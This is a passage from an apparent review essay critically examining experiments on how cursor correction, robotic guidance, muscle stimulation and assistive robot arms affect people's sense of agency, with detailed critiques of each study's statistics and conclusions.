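The jump from mild to medium assistance is reasonable evidence of a change, but a tipping point also requires binding to stay flat before the jump, and the evidence for that is poor. Mild assistance could have weakened binding by as much as 27 milliseconds, about the size of the jump, without the experiment detecting it. A straight line rising from −18 to 9 milliseconds would pass within about 10 milliseconds of all four averages. The gradual loss that Coyle and colleagues originally expected is therefore still possible. They also reported tests only between neighbouring strengths, so they gave no direct comparison of medium or high assistance with none.

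Only the differences between conditions are informative about agency. Coyle and colleagues describe positive errors as a loss of agency, but an error of zero has no special meaning in this experiment. The true intervals averaged 417 milliseconds and the middle of the answer scale was 500, so participants whose answers drifted toward the middle would have overestimated on average, however much agency they felt.

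A larger problem is that the program moved the pointer but played no part in the click. The interval that people judged began when they pressed the mouse button themselves, and the click caused the beep in the same way at every strength of assistance. The result shows a loss of agency over the movement only if that loss carries over to the click. This could happen, but stronger assistance also changed what came before the click. The pointer probably reached the target sooner, and at high strength the hand might already have been resting. An unassisted condition with nearer or larger targets would have been a useful control, because it would make the approach just as quick without any pull on the pointer.

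Coyle and colleagues also reported no figures for speed or accuracy, which they acknowledged were not their main interest. But a sweet spot is a trade-off between performance and sense of agency, and they measured only sense of agency. If mild assistance hardly helped participants, it's not surprising that it didn't reduce their sense of agency.

It isn't clear how much of the assistance people noticed. In pilot studies, many were unaware of the differences in assistance at mild and medium strength. In the main experiment, their answers to an open question about "any problems" with each block suggested that they could tell all three assisted conditions from the unassisted one. They may therefore have noticed the mild help and still felt in control, as Coyle and colleagues believe, but they weren't asked to rate their control.

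### A push on the hand

The reaching experiment had blocks in which the motors pushed the handle toward the correct target or a wrong one, and a block in which they did not push it. In each block, the 22 participants made 135 reaches of 15 centimetres to whichever of the three targets lit up. One target was straight ahead, and the other two were 30 degrees to the left and right.

The experiment used a delayed cursor instead of a beep. The cursor lagged behind the hand by 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds. The target turned black when the hand arrived and white when the cursor caught up, and participants estimated the time between the two changes on a scale from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds. After each block, they also rated their agreement with four statements, including one that they felt they were controlling the cursor's movement. Endo and colleagues converted these ratings to a score from 0 to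 1.

To find out how much of the motion came from the person, they calculated a "manipulation share". The handle measured the force from the hand, h, and the computer knew the guiding force, g. Where the two opposed each other, part of each was wasted:

cancelled force = ½ × sign(h) × (|h| + |g| − |h + g|)

person's effective force = h − cancelled force

The manipulation share is the person's effective force as a percentage of all the force that moved the handle. If the hand pushes with 6 newtons and the motor adds 4 in the same direction, the person's share is 60 per cent. If the motor instead pushes with 4 newtons against the hand's 6, then 4 cancel out. The remaining 2 newtons all come from the person, so their share is 100 per cent even though the motor opposed them. The share is therefore a poor measure of effort or control.

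| Guiding force | Average error (ms) | Agency score (0–1) | Manipulation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the lit target | −77.6 | 0.68 | 77.4% |
| None | −56.0 | 0.76 | 100% (by definition) |
| Toward a wrong target | −46.9 | 0.56 | 80.3% |

Endo and colleagues emphasise that people reported more agency with the correct push than with the wrong one, despite contributing less. The averages for both binding and the questionnaire are consistent with this, but the effect of the force on binding was not significant overall (p = 0.115). It depended on the delay, with the expected pattern at 300 and 500 milliseconds but not at 700. The difference in agency scores between correct and wrong pushes was also not significant (p < 0.07). Wrong pushes did clearly lower the questionnaire score compared with no push.

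Binding was about 22 milliseconds stronger on average with the correct push than with unaided movement, but the agency score was 0.08 lower. Endo and colleagues reported no significant difference for either measure. Their data suggest that correct assistance is better for the sense of agency than incorrect assistance, but give little reason to think that it is better than no assistance.

The claim that people contributed less depends on a statistically significant gap of three percentage points. The gap was so small because of the layout of the targets. Seen from the starting position, a wrong target was 30 or 60 degrees away from the right one, so a push toward it also moved the hand partly toward the right target. At its 10-newton peak, the push applied about 8.7 newtons in the right direction when the targets were 30 degrees apart, and 5 newtons when they were 60 degrees apart.

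The correct push did not measurably help either. Participants took 543 milliseconds on average to reach the target, and the guiding force had no detectable effect on this time. The targets were large and the participants were healthy young adults who missed on only 2.7 per cent of trials overall, so there was little to correct. The force that hand and motor wasted against each other peaked at about 5 newtons on average, with no detectable difference between correct and wrong pushes.

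Binding and agency scores correlated within people (r = −0.41), with shorter estimates going with higher scores. This is some evidence that they share a cause, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Endo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had little statistical power. All four of their agency statements were worded positively, so a general tendency to agree could have raised the scores.

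### An autopilot that takes over whole steps

Much stronger effects appear when a machine takes over decisions as well as movements. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, with no particular expertise in flying, supervise a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft blocked the route, the participant or the machine had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the conflict was resolved.

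At the lowest level of automation, the participant chose the heading, set it and pressed the button. At the second level the computer chose the heading, and at the third it also set the heading, leaving the participant only the button press. At the highest level the computer did all three. Participants estimated the time between the button press and the message, and after each block they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre.

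Every increase in automation lengthened the estimates and lowered the ratings. The within-person correlation between the two measures across the four levels averaged −0.84. However, each correlation used only four points, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly.

Berberian and colleagues' result is relevant to the cursor experiment because binding changed even though the person still pressed the button. The press and the message were the same whether the participant or the computer had chosen the heading, yet the interval seemed longer when the computer had chosen it. This supports the assumption that losing control earlier in a task can affect how people experience a later action. However, picking and setting a heading also kept participants busier, which could itself change how long the interval seemed. The study also found no significant effect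 of automation at 750 milliseconds, the only delay close to the range in the cursor and reaching experiments.

The autopilot also took over a decision rather than improving a movement. It removed the need to use the scroll wheel or the button, but never altered what a participant did with them. A wider choice of actions seems to strengthen the sense of agency, as Pagliari and colleagues also note, so the loss of choice might explain much of the flight result. In the cursor experiment, people chose their target at every strength. The flight task therefore can't show how much agency someone loses when a machine straightens their path to a target they chose.

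### Stimulated muscles

Electrical muscle stimulation can assist a movement by making the person's own muscles contract. Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, used it to speed up a finger movement. Seventeen people held down a switch, let go and pressed it again as fast as they could. Letting go triggered a current that bent the finger, either immediately or after 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 milliseconds. A tone followed 250 milliseconds after the press. People judged the times with a Libet clock and, after each block, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed they had caused the press. In a sham condition, they felt a current that didn't move the finger.

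Stimulation after 0 or 20 milliseconds made the press significantly faster than in the sham condition. The perceived time of the press shifted significantly toward the tone only at 20 milliseconds. Nagai and colleagues take this shift as a sign that the movement still felt intentional, so they recommend that timing.

The average shifts don't justify singling out that timing. The perceived time of the press shifted by 23 milliseconds, the same as in the sham condition, where people did all the pressing themselves, and less than the 31 milliseconds when the current came after 60 milliseconds. The difference was that those other two shifts varied more from person to person. The team also tested eight conditions without correcting for the number of tests, and p = 0.016 would not be significant after such a correction.

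The perceived time of the tone shifted toward the press in every condition, including when the current moved the finger without any voluntary press. Adding this to the shift of the press toward the tone gives a total binding of 121 milliseconds for the recommended timing, 118 for the involuntary movement and 146 for the sham. By that measure, an assisted press is similar to an involuntary one. But the tone also shifted strongly in an earlier experiment where people only felt the sham current and didn't press anything, so the totals may be a poor measure of agency.

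The ratings are easier to interpret. People reported less agency at all six timings than with the sham, but much more than when the current produced the whole movement. At 20 milliseconds, the median rating was 4 out of 7. In a follow-up with ten men, who pressed in response to a light, the same timing again sped up the press, and ratings were not significantly lower than with the sham, though ten people are too few to show that agency was not reduced. The stimulation also only sped up correct movements, rather than correcting wrong ones.

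### Cursors shared with a computer or driven by the brain

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, tested a machine that took far more control of the movement. Participants held a motorised arm and guided a cursor to one of two virtual buttons, which produced a tone. In one condition, a computer shared control of the cursor. It picked a button at random and steered towards it without ever switching, while the motors pulled the participant's hand along.

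The cursor sat halfway between the person's position and the computer's, but the person had very little influence over it because the program kept adjusting its own position to keep the midpoint on its planned path. If the hand strayed two centimetres to the left, the computer's position moved two centimetres to the right.

On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated their agency at 2.57 when they acted alone and −2.24 with the computer. The 41 people in the interval analysis gave estimates that averaged 495 milliseconds alone and 488 with the computer, and partner type had no significant overall effect on them. The computer ignored what the person wanted, so this wasn't input correction. But the result, like the flickering shapes in the experiment by Gutzeit and colleagues, is a reason not to treat the unchanged estimates under mild assistance as proof that people still felt in control.

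Woolford and Suzuki think binding depends mainly on how predictable the movement and its result are. The computer's movements were smooth and regular, so people could tell when the button would go down even though they weren't controlling the movement. They also point out that some people may have intentionally followed the computer, which would be a kind of intention without much control.

With the computer, estimates for the shortest delay rose from 314 to 341 milliseconds and those for the longest fell from 682 to 632, a change that the averages don't show. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021), people pressed a key either with their own hand or with a robotic hand that they controlled by imagining a movement. With the robotic hand, they also gave longer estimates for the shortest delay and shorter ones for the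 longest, with no overall difference. People may simply find it harder to time an action that they don't perform in the usual way. Coyle and colleagues published only averages across the three delays, so readers can't tell whether the same thing happened when their program moved the pointer.

The robotic hand received no correction either, but a second study by Caspar and colleagues suggests that binding follows felt control only loosely. Across individual trials, people gave slightly shorter time estimates when they felt more in control. The correlation was −0.106, so felt control accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in estimates.

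Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, studied an unusual case of correction using a brain-controlled cursor. They asked people to imagine clasping their left or right hand. A computer read the direction from electrical activity at the scalp and moved the cursor that way. On some trials the computer reversed the cursor, which usually sent it the wrong way because the computer usually read the brain activity correctly. People said they felt in control on only 20 to 34 per cent of the reversed trials, compared with 84 per cent when the cursor was neither reversed nor delayed.

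But when the computer misread the brain activity, the reversal corrected the cursor's direction. People then tended to feel in control, much as they did on ordinary trials when the cursor went where they wanted. How well the brain activity matched the instruction explained almost none of the remaining variation in their answers. Evans and colleagues collected yes-or-no judgements and did not measure binding, and only eight people did the reversed trials. Participants also only imagined moving, so they had no hand movement to compare with the cursor. Someone using a mouse or a motorised handle can make that comparison, and may notice a correction that a person imagining the movement would miss.

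### Why the two main experiments may disagree

The cursor experiment compares help with no help, whereas the main conclusion of the reaching experiment rests on comparing good help with bad. A push toward the wrong target would probably reduce people's sense of agency at least a little. The conflict is narrower when both experiments are compared with unaided movement. Binding was about 27 milliseconds weaker with medium assistance in the cursor task and 22 milliseconds stronger with a correct push in the reaching task. Neither team reported that its difference was statistically significant, so chance could account for much of the conflict. Limerick and colleagues describe research by Kumar and Srinivasan in which control over the details of a movement made no difference to the sense of agency once people controlled the goal. If that applies here, the effect being measured in both experiments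 may be close to zero.

If the conflict is real, the lag in the reaching task might explain it. The cursor trailed the hand by at least 300 milliseconds, and cue integration predicts that people facing such a lag rely more on other signs of control, such as the hand moving smoothly to the right place. The mouse pointer had no added lag, which would have made the program's pull more disturbing. But on this account, a correct push should help more as the lag increases, and in the reaching task the pattern disappeared at the longest delay. Endo and colleagues suspect that longer intervals are just harder to judge.

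Predictability might also explain why estimates were shorter with correct pushes. A correct push always went toward the lit target, while a wrong one could go toward either of the other two. If Woolford and Suzuki are right about binding, this difference alone could have shortened the estimates. Predictability explains the cursor experiment less well, because people decided for themselves when to click.

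The judged interval also started at different points in the two tasks. In the reaching task, it began when the hand arrived, only a few hundredths of a second after the push had ended on an average trial. This ties the measurement more closely to the assisted movement than a separate click does, but it also makes the start of the interval less certain, because the motor could have changed when people felt their own movement end.

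Neither experiment can show what happens when someone badly needs correction. The participants could all use a mouse or reach for a large target without help, and neither team demonstrated that its machine improved the result. Someone who usually misses might welcome a pull that a skilled user finds intrusive. Binding research has included at least one person with a severe disability. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* describes a tetraplegic participant whose brain implant triggered muscle stimulation in the hand, but that work examined how people experience the timing of their intentions and not how assistance affects their sense of agency.

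The two teams also didn't test how much control people actually still had. At the highest strength in the cursor experiment, the pointer went to the nearest target as soon as it left the square. Someone who changed their mind halfway would have had to drag it back across the screen against the pull, and their control depends a great deal on whether they could have.

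## Assistive robots: control ratings and what users prefer

Roboticists mostly measure whether users of a robot arm feel in control by asking them for ratings. They also look at how much help users choose, and sometimes treat that choice as evidence about the sense of agency. The ratings show a clear loss of agency as the robot takes over more of the command. The choices are harder to interpret, because people can turn down help for reasons largely unrelated to how much control they feel.

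### Ratings at five robot shares

Collier and colleagues had their 24 participants steer a seven-jointed arm to a small can of tomato paste. Pushing the joystick moved the gripper forwards, backwards or sideways, and twisting it moved the gripper up or down. Each person made five pairs of grasps without knowing the robot share. The second grasp in each pair used a share of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the first used a share that differed from it by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. After each pair, participants judged which grasp had involved more assistance, or whether the two were equal. They also rated the second grasp on a five-point scale for four statements:

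- The arm moved just as they wanted, as if it obeyed their will.
- They felt that they were controlling its movement.
- The arm did not move in the way they intended (scored in reverse).
- They felt that they were causing the movement they saw.

Ratings on all four statements fell as the robot's share rose. Collier and colleagues used the wrong statistical test, one that assumes different people rated each share, when in fact everyone rated every share. But the p-values were all below one in a billion, so a better test probably wouldn't overturn the result.

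Most of the drop came in the middle of the range. All four ratings fell significantly when the robot's share of the command rose from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.75, but none did when it rose from 0 to 0.25 or from 0.75 to 1. With only 24 ratings per share, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss, so it doesn't establish that a robot can take a quarter of the command without reducing the user's sense of agency.

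The comparisons between grasps suggest why a small share might barely reduce the sense of agency. When the shares in a pair differed by 0.1, most people called them equal. At differences of 0.2 and above, more people answered correctly than incorrectly. A share of 0.25 is only just above that threshold, and the comparator model predicts no loss of agency from a mismatch that people don't notice. Participants weren't especially accurate, though, averaging three correct answers out of five when guessing would have given about 1.7.

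The procedure may have made the drop in ratings steeper. Participants had seen a diagram of how the robot's command altered theirs, and they rated both their control and how much the robot was helping. Contrast with the previous grasp could also have made unassisted steering seem freer and full assistance more restrictive, because an unassisted grasp always followed one with equal or more assistance, and a fully assisted grasp always followed one with equal or less.

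The third statement is a problem for theories that explain agency by goals alone. The computer always headed for the right can, and more help generally gave a more direct route. If people compared only the outcome with their goal, they should have agreed that the arm moved as they intended, however much the computer helped. Instead, they agreed less as the computer's share rose. Schreiner and colleagues hid the cursor from their participants, whereas these participants could watch the arm depart from their command.

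### Path length and agency

Collier and colleagues measured performance by the length of the gripper's path, counting shorter paths as better. Across all 120 rated grasps, agency scores tended to be higher when the path was longer (r = 0.52), and path length accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in the scores. They concluded that there may be a trade-off between performance and the sense of agency.

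The correlation between path length and agency ratings adds very little to the finding that ratings fell. A larger robot share lowers the ratings and also shortens the path, because the robot's command is a straight line to the can. Pooling all five shares would therefore produce a positive correlation even if path length and agency were unrelated at any given share.

The connection could even run the other way. Suppose that three people steer without help, travel 60, 70 and 80 centimetres, and give agency scores of 5, 4.5 and 4. With full help the same people travel 40, 42 and 44 centimetres and give scores of 2.5, 2 and 1.5. In both conditions, the people with the longest paths feel least in control. But if all six grasps go into one calculation, the correlation is +0.78. (These figures are made up.)

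The p-value for the real correlation is also too small, because the analysis treats 120 grasps by 24 people as independent observations. Each person rated five grasps, and someone who rates generously will tend to do so every time. A better analysis would compare grasps in which the robot had the same share of control, and allow for differences between people.

Some grasps in which the robot had a high share of control followed nearly optimal paths and were still rated above 3, the neutral point. Collier and colleagues take this as a sign that engineers can find settings that perform well with a tolerable loss of agency. They may be right, but they don't know why those grasps were different. The participants might have steered so accurately that the robot had little to change, or they might just have rated generously.

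### The disagreement angle

If accurate steering does protect the sense of agency, the robot share alone is a poor guide to how much a user is losing. Collier and colleagues calculate their proposed measure, the angle between the commanded and executed directions, as:

disagreement angle = arctan2(|output × user|, output · user)

The first term is the size of the cross product of the two directions, which grows as they diverge. The second is their dot product, which is largest when they agree. In the earlier example, the command from the shaking hand was (0.6, 0.8), the cup was straight ahead, and a robot share of 0.5 produced an output of (0.3, 0.9). The size of the cross product is |0.3 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.6| = 0.3, and the dot product is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9. The angle between the command and the output has a tangent of 0.3/0.9, so it is about 18 degrees.

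At the same setting, a steadier hand produces less disagreement. With a robot share of 0.75, the hand that points 37 degrees off course produces a disagreement of 28 degrees. A hand only 10 degrees off would produce about 7.5 degrees, and perfect aim would produce none at any share. The measure therefore implies that the people who need the most correction lose the most feeling of agency.

A robot can calculate this angle many times a second without interrupting the user with questions. Collier and colleagues suggest using the angle to monitor agency during a task and keep agency from falling too far. For example, a controller could lower the robot's share of control whenever the angle passed some limit. However, it would then withdraw help just when the person was furthest off course.

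The evidence for the measure is still thin. Large average angles mostly went with agency scores below neutral, but they also mostly came from high robot shares, so this comparison has the same pooling problem as path length. Collier and colleagues present the angle as a proxy for the feeling of agency because it follows the comparator model, but they checked it against questionnaire answers, which measure the judgement of agency. For a hand at a constant angle, each increase of 0.25 in the robot share adds about the same amount of disagreement (9 degrees in the cup example), but the ratings hardly changed at either end of the range. The five-point scale alone could have caused this.

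The calculation also assumes that people expect the arm to go where the joystick points. Someone with a tremor may expect it to go where they meant to point. At a robot share of 1, the joystick's direction has no effect, so a person who realises this can stop aiming and hold the stick in any direction. The angle might then be large because they were happy to let the robot steer.

### A robot with a different target

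In these grasps, the robot always had the same goal as the person. *The Sense of Agency, Sense of Body Ownership* (Takechi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) also tested a robot with a different goal. Twenty participants moved a tracker worn on the hand, and a robotic arm followed it to pick up balls. The robot's share of control was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In some conditions the robot aimed for the same ball as the participant, and in others it aimed for the ball next to it.

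When the user and the robot had the same target, ratings of control again fell as the robot share rose. But the median was slightly higher at a robot share of 0.25 than with no help, which surprised Takechi and colleagues. They reported no significant difference, so this is at most a hint that mild help can raise agency. It fits the finding that a quarter share reduced agency only a little for Collier's participants.

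When the targets differed, participants at shares of 0.5 and above always picked up the robot's ball instead of their own, and they rated their control lower than when the targets matched. So at those shares, changing their minds would have had no effect even when the targets matched. They still rated their control higher in that condition, presumably because the arm was going where they wanted anyway. The ratings reflected the agreement between person and robot as well as the person's power to decide, and an experiment in which the robot always aims for the person's target can't separate the two.

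### What people did with a dial

In the second part of their study, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial they could turn before or during a grasp to set the robot share anywhere from 0 to 1. The easier task was to grip the side of a thin water bottle, and the harder one was to lift a golf ball off its tee. Each person did eight recorded trials after some practice, and the experimenters told them that speed didn't matter.

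The average setting was at or near 0.5, an even split, in 53.6 per cent of the 192 trials. The dial started at 0.5 every time, and in two-thirds of the trials people didn't move it during the grasp. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have biased the result, so it isn't clear evidence that people prefer an even split. Only 15.6 per cent of trials included a change large enough for people to notice, and the researchers suspect that working the dial while steering took too much attention.

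The trials at the extremes are more informative, because people had to turn the dial to get there. The average share was near 1 in about 20 per cent of trials (about 39) and at 0 in 4.7 per cent (about 9). So when people moved well away from the default, they chose full help about four times as often as none, although full help had received some of the lowest agency ratings. These trials could come from as few as five people and two people respectively, but they don't support the idea that people generally avoid settings that make them feel less in control.

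Collier and colleagues could have tested that idea directly, since the same people rated their agency and then chose their settings. But they don't report whether the people whose ratings fell most also chose the lowest settings.

### Chosen settings after spinal cord injury

In an earlier experiment, *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) gave a similar choice to 13 uninjured people and four potential users of such an arm, who had spinal cord injuries high in the neck. A joystick can't control all six directions and rotations of a robot hand at once, so participants had to switch between modes, for instance from moving the hand to tilting it. The robot's share of control rose as it became more confident about the target, up to a maximum. Participants tried the arm with no help and with three preset levels, then asked an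 operator for "more" or "a little less" until they were satisfied.

They did this for two tasks, for a total of 34 rounds of adjustment. In seven rounds, the chosen setting was slower than maximum help by at least one standard error, and in 14 it needed more mode switches. Gopinath and colleagues infer that some users gave up performance to keep more control.

The figure for speed is weak evidence of this. Speed was averaged over only three trials per setting, so even if the chosen and maximum settings were equally fast, the chosen one would appear that much slower by chance in roughly six to nine of 34 rounds. Users also started adjusting from the middle preset, and some may simply have stopped before reaching the maximum. The questionnaire asked how much the user and the system had each contributed, but not whether users felt in control.

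When participants adjusted the help again for the second task, the uninjured ones reduced it and performed worse, while the injured ones increased it and performed better. Both changes in help were statistically significant, though one is based on four people. If this result holds up, experiments with healthy volunteers will underestimate how much help disabled users want.

### Satisfaction with manual control

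Roboticists often cite *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) as evidence that disabled users prefer to do things themselves. In this trial, ten people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm to fetch household objects from two shelves, in weekly sessions for three weeks. One group controlled each movement and rotation of the gripper. The other clicked on an object in a camera image, and the robot fetched it.

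Afterwards, the participants rated how the device affected their competence, adaptability and self-esteem, in a questionnaire scored from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00, although the automatic mode was quicker and took fewer commands. Kim and colleagues concluded that the manual users were more satisfied.

Collier and colleagues report no statistical test of that difference. If each group had five people, its standard error would be about 0.32, considerably more than the 0.19 difference itself. The automatic group also scored higher on self-esteem (1.90 against 1.70). Nobody tried both modes, so the manual group can't have preferred manual mode to automatic, although Collier and colleagues describe the participants as comparing the two.

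In exit interviews, users expressed satisfaction with being in charge during manual operation, but they also thought the robot's autonomy could benefit them. The final journal account, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, suggests another source of satisfaction. Over the three weeks, the manual users improved markedly and came to complete tasks about as fast as the automatic group, though they still worked harder. Learning to do something difficult can be satisfying, and a questionnaire about competence could well reflect that satisfaction.

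The 2010 report also found that users who needed more clicks tended to be less satisfied. This correlation was strong in the automatic group (r = −0.90) but much weaker in the manual group (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues think people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. If so, an automatic mode may be unpopular because it fails too often, and making it more reliable would help without giving the user more control.

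### Feeding robots

Eating is a good test of what people want to control, since a meal involves many small decisions that most people make without help. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) asked ten people with mobility impairments to try a robot arm that fed them pieces of fruit on a fork. In the low-autonomy mode, the user chose how the robot speared the fruit, when it approached and how it presented the fork. In each of the partly autonomous modes, the robot took over one of these decisions, sometimes making a mistake the researchers had planned. Eight more people watched videos of the robot and answered questions online.

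Ratings of control and of willingness to use the robot did not differ significantly between the levels of autonomy, in person or online. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude only that more autonomy isn't always better, because users had no clear preference for it. With ten people, they could have missed a preference in either direction. Collier and colleagues cite this work as showing that people tended to prefer more effort and more control, which is more definite than the original conclusion.

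Even the low-autonomy mode left all the steering to the robot. One participant, who had used a similar arm without any automation, estimated that getting one piece of fruit to his mouth under manual control would take about 45 minutes, while trials in the study took a minute and a half on average. Another participant disliked the step-by-step choices and wanted to give a single command, but still wanted to set the speed. People with more severe limitations gave significantly higher scores on the questions about control and effort.

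More recent work removes the need for a command. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a feeding robot that predicts when the user is ready for another bite, using sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing, talking and head movements. The 15 participants without impairments rated their feeling of control at least as high as with other methods. Two people with motor impairments also used the system at home.

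Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, analysed what those 17 people wrote about the robot, together with comments from 26 people without impairments who used a different feeding robot, which adjusted its speed and distance in response to signs of discomfort in the user's face. In both groups, most of the relevant comments described a robot that responded to the person. One participant with an impairment felt in control of the meal because the robot stopped when they wanted it to. A few people preferred to open their mouth as a deliberate signal because they knew exactly what effect the signal would have.

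These comments show that people can feel in control without steering or giving orders, provided the machine responds to them. They are less useful for measuring how strong that feeling is. One member of the team coded each set of comments, and some of the team had helped build the robots. For the second robot, the question was which behaviour people would choose and why. Gupta and colleagues then sorted many of the reasons under "sense of control", including that the robot was faster or came closer, but a person may want a faster robot because they are hungry, not because it makes them feel more in control.

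### The same robots, different tasks

Preferences and agency come apart most clearly in a survey about household robots. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four robots to 21 people, all between 18 and 34, who had little experience of using robots. Participants rated how much agency they would feel with each one, using six questions about matters such as control, predictability and responsibility. They then ranked the robots for a series of household tasks. Yang's team used a statistical model to predict agency from who controlled the robot or its program:

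| Robot | Predicted agency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts alone | 2.5 |
| It acts alone with the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that users keep a high sense of agency over an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. That robot's predicted score is higher than the factory-programmed one's but still below the middle of the scale. The researchers also conclude that involving a third party reduces agency more than autonomy does. This conclusion depends on counting the manufacturer as a third party and on which robots one compares. Going from steering the robot to teaching it lowers the score by 0.9 points, and going from teaching it to using the manufacturer's program lowers it by nearly the same amount, 1.0.

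The rankings changed with the task. For watering plants or fetching the post, people mostly preferred one of the two robots that act alone. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching prescribed medicine, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. They had rated their agency only once for each robot, before seeing the tasks, so the agency ratings alone can't explain why the rankings changed.

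People also gave many other reasons for their preferences. Some didn't want a stranger to see their post. Some wanted a human, even a hired one, to operate the robot that played board games with their mother. Others gave a lower rank to the robot they would steer themselves because they doubted they could steer it well. Any of these reasons could change someone's preference without changing how much control they feel.

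The participants only read descriptions and watched a video, so their ratings are predictions of a feeling they had not experienced. Also, none of the robots corrected a person's steering. The survey is useful here mainly because it shows that people can want manual control because of risk or mistrust, and that they may accept an expected loss of agency when little is at stake.

### Correction for people who need it

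Few experiments have tested real input correction with users whose commands are imprecise. One is Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*. Two people with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) controlled a robot arm through electrodes in the brain. The signals were noisy, and the arm often knocked objects over or missed them.

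The robot didn't help until the hand entered a cone-shaped region around an object. Inside the cone, its share rose smoothly, reaching one half about 15 centimetres from the ideal grasping position and almost 1 at that position. The person still had to close the hand, and could regain full control by steering out of the cone. The help made a large difference:

| Task | Success with help | Success without help | Difficulty with help (1–10) | Difficulty without help (1–10) |
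|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person, moving cubes | 78% | 22% | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Second person, moving cubes | 46% | 0% | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Second person, choosing between two cubes | 92% | 46% | 1.4 | 5.6 |

The last task is a rare test of actual control. The experimenters told the man which of two cubes to lift but didn't tell the robot, which had to infer the target from his steering. He lifted the right cube in 22 of 24 trials with help and 11 of 24 without, and with help he lifted the wrong one only once. The correction made the outcome depend more on what he was trying to do. Takechi's robot made the outcome depend less on the person's intention when its share of control was high, because it had already chosen a ball and applied its full share from the start. This robot helped only after the person had committed to an object.

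Neither participant rated their sense of agency. Downey and colleagues report that both recognised when the help was active but never said it interfered with what they intended. That is encouraging, but people who have just done something they could hardly do before may not think to complain about a small loss of control.

*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) draws on other experiments, in which a tetraplegic man rated his sense of agency over hand movements that he triggered through a brain implant. Those experiments examined how brain activity and sensory feedback relate to agency, and didn't vary how much a machine corrected him. Researchers can also recruit larger groups of disabled people. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024) tested shared control with 24 people who had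 limited use of their arms, as many as Collier and colleagues recruited from the general population.

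## Screen tasks in which corrected input felt more controlled

People who steered robot arms mostly reported less control as the machine contributed more. But in several experiments with dots and cursors on screens, people reported more control when a program corrected their input than when it didn't. This happened mostly when they were unaware of the correction or when the task was hard enough for them to need it.

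### Discarding the wrong key presses

In Wen and colleagues' dot task, 17 students used the left and right keys to steer a dot into a square 31 millimetres wide. The dot moved constantly at 124 millimetres a second and, if it left the screen, came back on the opposite side. Each student did 60 trials in random order, ten for every combination of delay (100, 400 or 700 milliseconds) and help (on or off). After each trial, they rated from 1 to 9 how much they felt the dot was under their control. The experimenters had warned them that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control, but hadn't mentioned the help.

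With a delay of 700 milliseconds, the dot covered nearly nine centimetres before it responded to a key, so it was easy to turn too far and then overcorrect. With help on, a press that would have turned the dot away from the square did nothing once the dot was roughly on course. Someone who kept pressing right for too long would see the dot hold a good heading and could easily mistake that for their own good timing.

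| Delay | Presses discarded with help | Effect of help on time and number of presses | Effect of help on control ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | No significant change | None (p = 0.997) |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | Faster, fewer presses | Higher (p < 0.05) |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | Faster, fewer presses | Higher (p < 0.01) |

At the longest delay, the program discarded half of the students' commands, and they felt more in control than when it carried out all of them. The average loss of actual control that Wen and colleagues report, about 42 per cent, is just the average share of commands discarded. Those commands were mostly mistakes, and the dot reached the square sooner without them.

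Help had a modest effect on ratings. The correlation between each student's ratings and help averaged 0.14, compared with −0.38 for delay. The paper states that every student reported more control with help, but the correlations for help had a standard deviation of 0.19, which is larger than their average, so a few students probably felt slightly less in control with help.

Only one student noticed that the dot ignored many presses while it was heading for the square. The experimenters also asked how often a press had seemed to fail, but published no figures. Other students may have noticed failed presses without seeing a pattern, especially since they had been expecting some presses to fail.

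Wen and colleagues explain the results by cue integration, which accounts for the higher ratings at 400 and 700 milliseconds but fits the result at 100 milliseconds less well. If people were relying on the match between key and dot, losing nearly a third of their presses should have lowered their ratings, but the ratings didn't change. Perhaps this was because help didn't measurably improve performance at that delay, so there was no extra success to take credit for. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since a longer delay both made commands harder to follow and increased people's need for help.

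Performance can't be the whole explanation either. Students did at least about as well with help and a 400-millisecond delay as they did without help and a 100-millisecond delay, yet they rated their control lower with the longer delay. The delay itself seems to have reduced their sense of agency.

### What the path analysis can show

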